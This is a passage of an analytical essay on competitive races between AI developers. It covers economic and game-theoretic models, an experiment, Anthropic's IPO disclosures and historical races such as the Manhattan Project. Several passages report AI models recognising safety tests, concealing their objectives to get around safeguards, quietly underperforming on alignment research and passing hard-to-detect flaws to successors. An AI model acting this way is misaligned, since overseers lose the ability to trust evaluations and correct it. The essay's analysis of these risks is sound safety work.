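Low spending on safety isn't enough evidence that competition is the cause, because there are other possible causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that much of the harm from AI may fall on people other than the developer, which gives companies less reason to prevent it. A developer may also be impatient for revenue. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the contest for the prize from impatience and from the harm that firms impose on each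 other. The 2013 model doesn't include impatience.

Changes in spending would be more informative. If the race model is right, a developer's safety work should shrink when a rival catches up and grow when the developer pulls ahead, even if its own AI models and its view of the danger haven't changed. An embedded evaluator could check this in the job logs by comparing safety compute in the weeks before and after a rival's strong release. The trailing developer should also do less safety work than the leader. Similarly, in a laboratory race by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), people who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, though this result came from exploratory analyses.

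A stricter test uses figures from both developers. In the model, the difference between the leader's safety work and its rival's equals the lead. If the leader did six months of safety work and the rival did three, the model implies that the rival is three months behind and that enmity is 0.5. If evaluators found that the rival was only two weeks behind, the model would be wrong about that race. Developers don't yet publish the figures needed for this test.

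The best evidence against the model so far comes from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Most observers considered OpenAI the leader in mid-2023, four months after it released GPT-4, so the model predicts that it would have put relatively more resources into safety. Yet the team was reportedly short of compute from the beginning, which suggests that something besides a close rival was limiting its budget. But the model describes the final race to a system that could cause a disaster, and OpenAI was not close to building one in 2023.

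Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining by six weeks is a weaker test, because a self-interested leader in the model with a lead of a few months could wait that long without tempting a rival to overtake. A delay long enough to tempt a rival would be a stronger test. In the 2013 model, the rival responds by cutting safety and taking first place. If rivals slowed down too, that would be more like Fudenberg and Koh's version, in which firms hold back as long as they can see others doing the same.

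## When do models and experiments predict more safety, and when less?

In the 2013 race model, a leader chooses more safety if it has a longer lead or feels less enmity toward its rival. Later models, which usually change one or two of the other assumptions, have mixed results. Cheaper chips can make a race safer or more dangerous, better safety methods can encourage racing, and a large enough danger can lead selfish firms to slow down.

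### Cheaper compute at the same safety share

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance, so one with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times out of three. In the main version of the model, any developer, including one that loses, can cause a disaster that harms everyone.

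The effect of cheaper compute depends on three numbers. α measures how quickly safety improves with safety compute, β how quickly performance improves with performance compute, and θ how much each gain in performance makes safety harder. When a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ).

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster doubles its safety and performance budgets, leaving its safety share unchanged. Its chance rises to about 91.5% if θ is 0.5 but falls to about 88% if θ is 1.5. When performance makes safety much harder, a growing developer has to raise its safety share to stay equally safe.

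Cheaper compute lets every developer expand, which makes the race more dangerous whenever θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues checked this numerically over many cases but did not prove it. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. GPT-6 Astra often recognized safety tests, which suggests that more capable models are harder to check, but that is one observation about one model.

A government or cloud provider could also sell cheap compute to a single developer. If the discount is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, and the favored developer can win while being safe. This fails if that developer wants powerful AI sooner for reasons other than beating its rivals. A modest discount can reduce safety even when it goes to the more careful developer, because the rival cuts corners to keep up and the careful one may not be able to compensate. If developers disagree about how hard safety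 is, helping the careful one is reliably better only when its rival is badly overconfident and only the winner can cause a disaster.

### More developers, same chips

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry moves resources from safety to speed.

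A simpler contest than theirs shows why this can happen. Suppose equal firms share 100 units, a firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that the winner's AI is safe is proportional to the winner's own safety spending. With two firms, spending 1% more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning by 0.5%. With five, it raises it by 0.8%, because a firm gains proportionally more from extra spending when its share of the total is smaller. Each firm would put about 67% of its resources into safety if there were two firms, 60% if there were three, and 56% if there were five.

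The winner's own safety spending falls much faster, from 33 units with two firms to 20 with three and 11 with five, because each firm has less to spend. Publishing safety research would offset part of that loss, since firms could use each other's results.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that below a critical market size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, while above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. In some of the cases they study, mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor can improve welfare. Rivals may even agree among themselves to reduce the number of competitors. Jensen and colleagues cite a result by Stafford and Trager that a leader with a large enough advantage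 has reason to share some technology with a laggard in exchange for the laggard leaving the race.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine?

The economist Li Gan quantifies the harm from competition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a constant share of compute for capabilities research, while 5% goes to safety and the rest to customers. The model is calibrated mainly to judgments in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so its results are illustrations, not forecasts.

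Racing developers put half their compute into capabilities research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximizes their joint payoff lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4.1%.

The developers in Gan's model are impatient, count only a third of the danger they add, and compete to win a commercial prize first. At racing speed, one more month would cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the period) by 0.083. Without a prize to win, developers would accept the extra month for a cut of just 0.0075, so most of the pressure must come from the contest. This is partly by assumption, because Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever level makes racing developers choose a 50% research share. No strength of contest would produce that choice if racing took less than about 13 months.

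The contest's share of the gap in risk depends on whether one removes the contest from the model before or after the shared hazard. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65% if full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and 44% if the risk is 25%.

In this model, raising the share of compute spent on safety reduces risk less than slowing down does. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% would cut the risk from racing only from 75% to 53.6%. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so a fivefold increase in the share makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. Nobody knows whether automated alignment research will have such weak returns.

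The common rule is far more drastic than anything developers did in 2026. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, a developer that takes 69 months at a constant research share puts about 0.06% of its compute into research. Research would nearly stop at first, though compute doubles every six months in the model. If only one developer adopted the rule, it would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. The White House Accord that six technology firms signed in September wouldn't slow the race in the model, since it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

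Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings at once, because nobody could get ahead. Real developers publish late and keep some research private, and their findings reach foreign rivals.

### When safer technology encourages racing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed, and the firms risk a disaster only while the leader's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Although the firms care only about profit, they may choose pacing, which here means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

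Firms compare the danger with the growth they would give up by slowing down. Let g be the pace of safety as a fraction of top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capability grows. If two firms slow down together, each loses (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α. With one set of values from the paper (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5), the losses are 0.5 and 1. If the disaster rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, two firms whose capabilities are both equal to the safety level behave as follows.

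| Disaster rate | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects the other to do |
| Above 1 | Pacing, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't |

Suppose the rate is 0.6 and a new safety method cuts it to 0.45. The technology is now a quarter less dangerous at any capability beyond the safety level, but the firms can no longer sustain pacing. They race and run a continuing risk that pacing would have avoided.

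Faster safety progress, by contrast, makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, pacing becomes possible at any disaster rate above 0.4, so the firms could pace again at 0.45. Better containment of misbehaving agents arguably resembles a lower disaster rate, while alignment research that keeps up with each new model resembles a higher g. If so, containment, the safety work that developers expanded most in 2026, is more likely to encourage racing than alignment research is.

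*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies international races. Fudenberg and Koh describe its model as a dynamic race to implement a risky technology in which waiting allows further learning. A safety advance can weaken this reason to wait. A state that stayed out because the technology was too dangerous may decide that it is now safe enough to enter the race. Total risk then rises if the extra racing adds more danger than the advance removed.

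Pacing also fails in Fudenberg and Koh's model if safety starts too far behind. The leader would have to wait so long for safety to catch up that it would rather race and risk disaster. A developer that postpones alignment research may therefore lose the incentive to slow down later.

### How soon rivals find out

Firms that pace have to notice when a rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building an AI model and deploying it, during which rivals can't see the model, so a firm can build a lead in secret. When the danger is in the middle range, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough.

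Better safety methods shorten the delay in detecting cheating that firms can tolerate. With the same example values and a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a delay of about 0.6 units of time when the disaster rate is 0.9, but only about 0.2 when it is 0.7. The units don't correspond to months, but in this example firms with the safer technology need to detect cheating about three times as fast. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators such as METR to speed up detection. For this to work, METR would have to tell rivals enough about an unreleased model, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in its 2026 assessment.

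Detection can't replace trust, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or never, and faster detection can make matters worse because each firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops first. Stopping is irreversible in that model, but real developers can resume after a pause, so they lose less by stopping first.

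### Short races and long ones

Predicted safety also depends on the expected length of the race. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategies earn most. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

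When a large prize is close, developers in the simulation often act unsafely, which leaves them worse off as a group. Suppose unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast. The group does better with everyone unsafe than with everyone safe only if the risk of a setback is below 33%. But an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and splits it with an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins nothing against an unsafe rival and splits the prize with a safe one. Across the two cases combined, the unsafe developer wins three times as much, before counting speed and setbacks. Unsafe behavior therefore spreads whenever the risk is below 78%. Between 33% and 78%, regulation would help the developers themselves.

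Developers have more reason to be safe when the prize is far away, because they have a long stream of ordinary income to lose. In one such example, with a 60% risk, safe and copying developers become the most common. A developer that expects recursive self-improvement within a year or two would therefore have less reason to be safe than one that expects decades of normal business, even if both face the same danger.

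Han and colleagues also conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking where the risk is low enough. They get similar results when a setback harms other developers too. But they measure social welfare as the developers' average benefit, which leaves out bystanders.

### What people did when they fell behind

Fernández Domingos and Han put people in a similar race. Participants from Prolific, an online recruitment site, played in pairs, each taking the role of a company. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points whatever the rival did, 2.4 instead of 1 when the rival chose safe development and 2 instead of 0.6 when the rival chose unsafe development. After round five, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player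 with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2. Winners could then lose all their earnings, and this risk rose with how often they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The two researchers recruited 471 people between June 2024 and July 2025 and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' two preregistered predictions, participants were no safer at 90% than at 60%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices. The 10% group's higher rate of unsafe choices may reflect who took part, because the researchers added that group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

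The best predictor of unsafe development was the rival's last move. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. This fits the models in which firms respond to restraint with restraint and to racing with racing, though the researchers caution that the association may not be causal.

The effect of falling behind is less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, being one more step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 58% chance into 65%. The estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect is reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

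The rules may also have produced some of the effect. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher pay from unsafe choices at no risk. A trailing AI developer is not protected from setbacks in this way.

Players in the experiment chose repeatedly and could respond to each other, as developers in a real race can. But they decided alone, for a few pounds, without having to worry about staff resigning, customers leaving or regulators stepping in, and their setbacks harmed nobody else. They also knew the exact risk and saw every move their rival made, which is much more than one developer knows about another. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, but weak evidence that trailing companies cut safety.

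### Conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety: it trusts its rivals to cooperate, gains a lot if everyone does, loses little if it cooperates alone, gains little by exploiting a careful rival, and expects a bad outcome if nobody cooperates.

Evidence of danger can reduce how much a company needs to trust its rival before it should cooperate, but a larger prize for the winner can make cooperating the worse choice at any level of trust. Suppose a company gets 10 if both cooperate, 4 if neither does, 2 if it cooperates alone and 9 if it exploits a cooperating rival. It should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. If evidence of danger lowers the outcome when neither cooperates from 4 to 3, a chance above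 one-half is enough. If a larger prize raises the gain from exploiting the rival from 9 to 12, the company does better by not cooperating, however much it trusts its rival.

The table compares the conditions from all these models with the record up to early December 2026. Some of the models predict speed or risk instead of spending, so "more" and "less" refer to safety spending or restraint.

| Assumption | Effect on safety | Did it hold among developers in 2026? |
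|---|---|---|
| Rivals are close behind | Less | Yes. Amodei said leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart |
| The first to arrive takes most of the prize | Less | Not yet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sold frontier models |
| Many developers share the industry's resources | Less | Yes, with at least those three at or near the frontier and Meta and xAI also competing |
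| Compute gets cheaper while performance makes safety much harder | Less | Unknown, because nobody has measured the second part |
| The race will end soon | Less | Partly. OpenAI aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028 |
| A developer has fallen behind | Less, on weak evidence | Unknown. Developers don't publish comparable figures on safety compute |
| A disaster would ruin every developer, and the risk is high | More | Partly. Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer a pause if everyone joined, but the year's accidents ruined nobody |
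| Safety knowledge keeps up with capabilities | More | Doubtful. OpenAI's chief scientist said no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough |
| Rivals quickly see each other's unreleased models | Usually more | Mostly no. Evaluators had some access but could publish only part of what they found |
| Developers trust rivals to reciprocate | More | Weakly. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly slowed down at different times, while Google kept releasing models |
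| One rule limits every developer's speed | More | No. The White House Accord has no speed limit |

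## Do rising stakes make developers more or less willing to pay for safety?

As AI gets more capable, the prize for building the best system grows, and so does the damage that system could do. A developer that gives safety work 6% of its research compute today might give it 30% once the danger is obvious, or 1% once the prize is close. The window would open while both the prize and the danger were growing, so today's safety share may be a poor guide to the share during the window.

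### Why willingness might rise

People seldom pay much to prevent a harm that nobody has seen. In 2023, warnings about uncontrolled AI agents were forecasts, but after July 2026 there was a real case. Some leaders were already worried. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, so further evidence would do more to persuade investors, politicians and less worried rivals than to persuade him.

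A catastrophe would also hurt the developer that caused it. Suppose a delay would cost a company 2% of its value, and the company faces a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would wipe it out. The delay benefits shareholders if it cuts that chance by about 1.8 percentage points. This threshold is the same for a company of any size, because a company worth ten times as much loses ten times as much from either the delay or the catastrophe. The threshold is lower when catastrophe is more likely. If the chance were 50%, a cut of about one point would justify the same delay.

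This self-interest has limits. If a rival might cause the same catastrophe, a developer that delays removes only its own part of the risk. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so its shareholders would lose the same amount whether the damage was twice the company's value or a hundred times that. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and most of the uninsured harm would fall on other people.

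Richer companies can afford more safety work, and Anthropic has become very rich. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, report that it had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June 2026, and earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of the year. The Indian Express, in *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), reports that it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same period. Even if all of that had paid for research, a 6% safety share would have cost about $540 million, which the interest alone would have covered nearly twice. Anthropic could easily pay for much more safety research, but it would have to take the chips from other uses.

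AI labor should also speed up safety research. If agents can do a year of alignment work in a month, a developer gets far more protection for each month it waits. But the same agents speed up capabilities research. If both become ten times as productive, a developer that moves compute to safety still gives up the same amount of capabilities research for each unit of safety research, measured in human research time. It gives up less only if agents speed up safety research more than capabilities research.

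### Why it might fall

A week's delay could put a developer further behind as AI takes over research. 80,000 Hours points out that if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. If a competitor had automated all of its research, it might make several months' progress in that time and keep speeding up. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate suggests this speedup has begun. At that rate, a six-week pause lets a rival make the progress that once took 12 weeks. The developer that pauses can also get more alignment research done in six weeks, provided its agents are as good at alignment as at capabilities.

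Short leads also matter more when progress is fast. If capability doubles every year, a developer with a three-month lead has systems about 19% more capable than its rival's. If capability doubles every three months, the same lead makes them twice as capable. A developer that expects to reach the faster rate soon has a strong reason to protect even a short lead.

Automation also changes who makes the decision. Developers currently need their researchers, who can object, sign petitions or leave, as some did in 2026. When agents do most of the research, a resignation does the company less harm, and a few executives can proceed over the objections of the rest. They may also have less time to think. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Concentrated control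 makes the outcome depend more on the views of a few people, who can also choose caution when investors and managers would not.

### When is the safety tax highest?

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the safety tax will rise and then fall as AI advances. He expects it to peak during mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems are somewhat smarter than people. The last column of the table applies his account to a leader that is only a few months ahead.

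| Stage | Safety tax | Why | Who could pay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI about as smart as people | Low | Such systems would struggle to build an independent power base or run their own leading AI company | The leader alone |
| Mild to moderate superintelligence | Highest | Systems can do enormous harm, and safety research may have fallen behind | Developers acting together, or governments |
| Strong superintelligence | Lower | Earlier systems have worked out how to build safe ones | The leader alone, if everyone got through the peak |

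A developer with a three-month lead could accept a one-month delay for safety and stay in first place. With a nine-month delay, it would lose the lead unless its rivals also slowed down.

Cotton-Barratt attributes the peak to differences in how quickly AI automates different kinds of research. Until AI is smarter than people, safety and capabilities research both move at roughly human speed, so neither can get far ahead of the other. With strong superintelligence, developers could probably automate both well, and progress in each would depend mainly on how much compute it received. In between, AI may be superhuman in some fields and mediocre in others.

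Cotton-Barratt suspects that capabilities research will be easier to automate first because it has better measures of success. An agent trying to make a model better at programming can run a programming test after every change, but an agent looking for a way to keep future models honest has no equivalent test. Alignment may also require judgment about which lines of research are safer, a skill he compares to competence in philosophy. He acknowledges that part of his argument would work equally well if safety research pulled ahead instead, and he isn't very confident about where the peak is.

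Cotton-Barratt's claim that the early tax is low looks weaker after 2026. He thought a misaligned system would struggle to survive unnoticed inside an AI company, because the company would be looking for it and would have far more hard power. The system could succeed only by knowing much more than the company did. But Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Amodei already calls the present the "most treacherous stretch" of AI development, while Cotton-Barratt expects the hardest part to come later. If Cotton-Barratt is right, a developer's willingness to wait six weeks now is weak evidence that it would wait nine months at the peak.

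He concludes that AI might help companies and countries make and enforce agreements, so developing those uses before the peak could make a high tax manageable. He also thinks people should do the political work early, before the tax gets too high for any single developer to bear.

### What a delay does to revenue

In its October 2026 IPO prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it needs more capable models to attract customers and increase revenue, and acknowledged that stronger safeguards can delay those models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. Around 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage, and most of them can leave quickly if a rival's model is better.

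Anthropic's growth rate gives a rough ceiling on the cost of delaying a model. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. If all of that growth depended on new models, a six-week delay would push back all later revenue by six weeks. At the second quarter's rate, sales would be about 34% lower than without the delay. At the third quarter's rate, they would be about 16% lower, a loss of nearly $4 billion over the next quarter. The true loss would be smaller, because old models keep selling and some growth comes from customers finding new uses for them. Still, $4 billion is about seven times the $540 million estimate for six months of safety compute, so it is cheaper for Anthropic to buy more safety compute than to delay a model.

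The proportional loss from a pause depends on how fast sales are growing, not how large they are. A developer whose sales growth is slowing might find a pause easier to afford, although its managers would probably feel more pressure to release something new. If recursive self-improvement sped up growth again, a pause of the same length would cost the developer a larger share of its revenue.

Anthropic's contracts for computing capacity add to the pressure. The Indian Express reports that the company must pay Google at least $114.5 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, and that it owes most of this money whether or not it uses the capacity. If sales fell during a pause, Anthropic would still have to pay most of these bills, but it could give the computing capacity to its alignment researchers.

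Enforcing rules against misuse can also cost developers revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, which would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. It keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would reduce its revenue. Anthropic did accept a loss in another case. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology.

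A prospectus is an awkward source for a company's intentions because lawyers list everything that could go wrong, so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned. A statement that safeguards could delay a model therefore doesn't show how often they will. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would pace its research only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay Anthropic announced a month later went somewhat further. Mowshowitz also thinks recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, since Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals without it. If so, the speed limits that Amodei wants lawmakers to impose would restrict what his investors are paying for.

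### What going public changes

Investors can't vote down Anthropic's safety spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This legally allows its directors to spend on safety but doesn't set an amount. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

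Investors can still sell, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to attract staff who are paid partly in shares. Anthropic was valued at $2 trillion when its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, but the value had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News. The shares rose on November 30, when Anthropic announced its delay, but that isn't much reassurance, because index funds were due to buy and nobody had yet seen how the delay would affect sales. A harder test will come when the company has to report a weak quarter and explain that it held back a model.

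Rivals may make that test harder. OpenAI confidentially filed for its own listing in June and expects to go public by early 2027, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Investors could then compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth every quarter, but would have no comparable figures for alignment research.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks market forces can also reward safety. In his "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice, gains from it, and so gives other companies a reason to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. He describes a similar but less regular effect among customers and the media. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques,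 which rivals can adopt without trusting its motives.

Amodei admits that this mechanism contains a conflict. A leading company has more influence over the others, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Suppose Anthropic's example persuades rivals to raise their safety share from 4% to 6% of research compute during a 24-month window. If its progress also pushes them to move faster and the window shrinks to 16 months, they do the same amount of safety research as before. Amodei believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without the company.

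Recruits and customers can also reward only what they notice. A candidate may know that a company admits outside evaluators, but not how much compute its alignment team gets. Customers often notice safeguards when the safeguards get in their way. In September 2026, shortly before its prospectus became public, Anthropic promoted new models that would intervene 85% less often in medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). More accurate filters could achieve this without allowing more misuse, so it isn't necessarily a retreat on safety, but Anthropic was advertising less interference rather than more safety.

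Automation could also weaken the recruiting incentive. Candidates have influence because good researchers are scarce, and a company that can run thousands of capable agents has less reason to care why a candidate turned it down. The race to the top may therefore work best before the window, by establishing practices that developers would be embarrassed to abandon later.

### Dangers that leave no visible sign

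An incident like the Hugging Face attack makes it easier for a developer to spend on safety, because the company knows what went wrong, the victim complains, and regulators ask questions. Its rivals see the same event and may become more cautious at the same time. This pressure mostly leads developers to guard against a repeat, as in 2026, when they spent heavily on security and containment.

Subtle misalignment may never cause an incident. A model could do slightly worse work on alignment research, or favor results that leave its own goals unchanged, and the only evidence might be an odd pattern in one company's experiments. The developer that found the pattern would have to decide whether to delay a profitable model based on ambiguous data that its rivals hadn't seen. Publishing the data could persuade rivals to slow down too, but it could also alarm customers and investors.

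Tests may even become more reassuring as the danger grows. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is misaligned, and it has a test that catches four out of five misaligned models and never flags a good one. If the model passes, the developer should lower its estimate to about 8%. But GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. If a misaligned model recognized tests half the time, and behaved perfectly whenever it did, a pass should lower the estimate only to about 20%. If it recognized every test, the estimate should stay at 30%. A developer that ignored this would feel safest, and probably spend least on safety, when its models were best at recognizing tests.

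Anthropic acknowledged much of this to investors. Its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and it warned that misaligned behavior could undermine that work and that its ability to measure alignment may decline. It also warned that models could pass on flaws to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Waiting for a visible sign of misalignment would then make the eventual fix more expensive, because the developer might have to retrain several generations of models instead of one.

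## Did competitors in earlier technology races spend on safety?

Race models predict that competitors cut back on safety when a rival is close. Five earlier races are a rough check on this prediction. Investigators and historians recorded decisions in these races more often than budgets, so none of them provides a safety share that can be compared with Anthropic's 6%.

| Race | How close the rival was | Who was harmed | What happened to the schedule |
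|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–1945 | Germany seemed close but was far behind | Two physicists died, and others received radiation doses | No pause in building the bomb |
| Moon landing, 1967 | The US and the Soviet Union both thought the other might win | Three American astronauts and one Soviet cosmonaut died | About 20 and 18 months without crewed flights |
| Boeing's 737 MAX | Airbus launched its competing jet nine months earlier | 346 passengers and crew died | 20 months out of service in the US |
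| Uber's self-driving cars, 2018 | Waymo, Google's sister company, was far ahead | One pedestrian died | Nine months without self-driving on public roads |
| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Leading companies finished about a week apart | A small number of recipients had rare, sometimes fatal, side effects | Two large US trials paused for safety reviews |

### Would the bomb set fire to the air?

The Manhattan Project checked its most extreme danger three years before the first atomic bomb test. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each heated region released more energy than it lost, the reaction could spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the discussions, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery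 than to risk ending humanity.

Further calculations soon convinced the group, including Teller, that the reaction would die out. In 1946, a year after the first test, Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument, comparing the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. They assumed the most dangerous value wherever the physics was uncertain, and the losses still exceeded the gains. But the margin shrank at very high temperatures, and they still called further work highly desirable.

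This check resembles alignment research more than anything else in these five races. The scientists found the danger through theory, before any accident, and put some of their best people on it. The check also took few resources, since a few theorists could do it before the factories were built. We don't know what the project's leaders would have done if it had required a year's delay.

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) criticizes how the Manhattan Project assessed the bomb's safety. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and scientists who wanted their country to have the bomb had a motive to find it safe. Ord suggests the project could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest case against proceeding, and a separate group to study the problem independently.

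His evidence that such calculations can fail is the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Los Alamos scientists predicted an explosion of 5 megatons, assuming that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other form, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. The scientists had spent longer on that calculation than on the ignition problem, and by then they knew more about fusion. An AI developer that checks its own model has both problems, because it keeps the details secret and wants to release the model.

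### Safety by hand at Los Alamos

The project paid less attention to ordinary radiation safety. Its doctors were responsible for health, which "was not a priority for either the military or the scientific community", according to a book by James Nolan reviewed in the Department of Energy's *‘Atomic Doctors’ Provides Context to Doctors’ Conflicts in Manhattan Project*. Stafford Warren, the project's medical chief, was committed to military speed, which strained his relations with the health division in Chicago, according to the Nuclear Museum. By 1944 radiation detectors were so scarce that Los Alamos started a program to develop its own. Ignorance also contributed. Louis Hempelmann, who ran the Los Alamos health group, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Health Physics* that radiation biology "was almost unknown".

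Physicists at Los Alamos needed to know how much uranium or plutonium would sustain a chain reaction, so they assembled pieces by hand until they were close to that amount. In 1945 the physicist Robert Wilson saw colleagues stacking cubes and realized, when someone switched a radiation counter back on, that a few more cubes could have been lethal. He complained angrily to Oppenheimer, but he had to leave the next day for Trinity, the first bomb test, and let the matter drop. "To this day, the incident is on my conscience," he said later, as quoted in APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014).

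Los Alamos did experiments with plutonium cores by hand "because of wartime urgency" until a second fatal accident, then moved them to remote control, Hugh Paxton writes in a history included in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety*. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian dropped a heavy brick onto a core and started a chain reaction. He died 28 days later. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was showing several people an experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to hold up one side of a metal shell. The shell slipped, and Slotin died nine days later. Seven other people in the room also received significant doses. Eight more accidental chain reactions occurred in the laboratory's experiments and reactors by 1962, and none killed anyone.

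Competition can explain how the practice began, but not why it continued. Japan had announced its surrender a week before Daghlian's accident, and Slotin's came nine months later. Germany had never been close to building a bomb. The United States spent $1.8 billion on the bomb in the last three years of the program, while the Germans never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. By late 1944 it was evident that the Germans had abandoned the bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who left Los Alamos for that reason.

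Ord thinks racing was reasonable given what the scientists knew at the time. Even so, people took risks to beat a rival who was barely competing, and kept taking them once they could have known better. AI developers also have to guess how good their rivals' unreleased models are.

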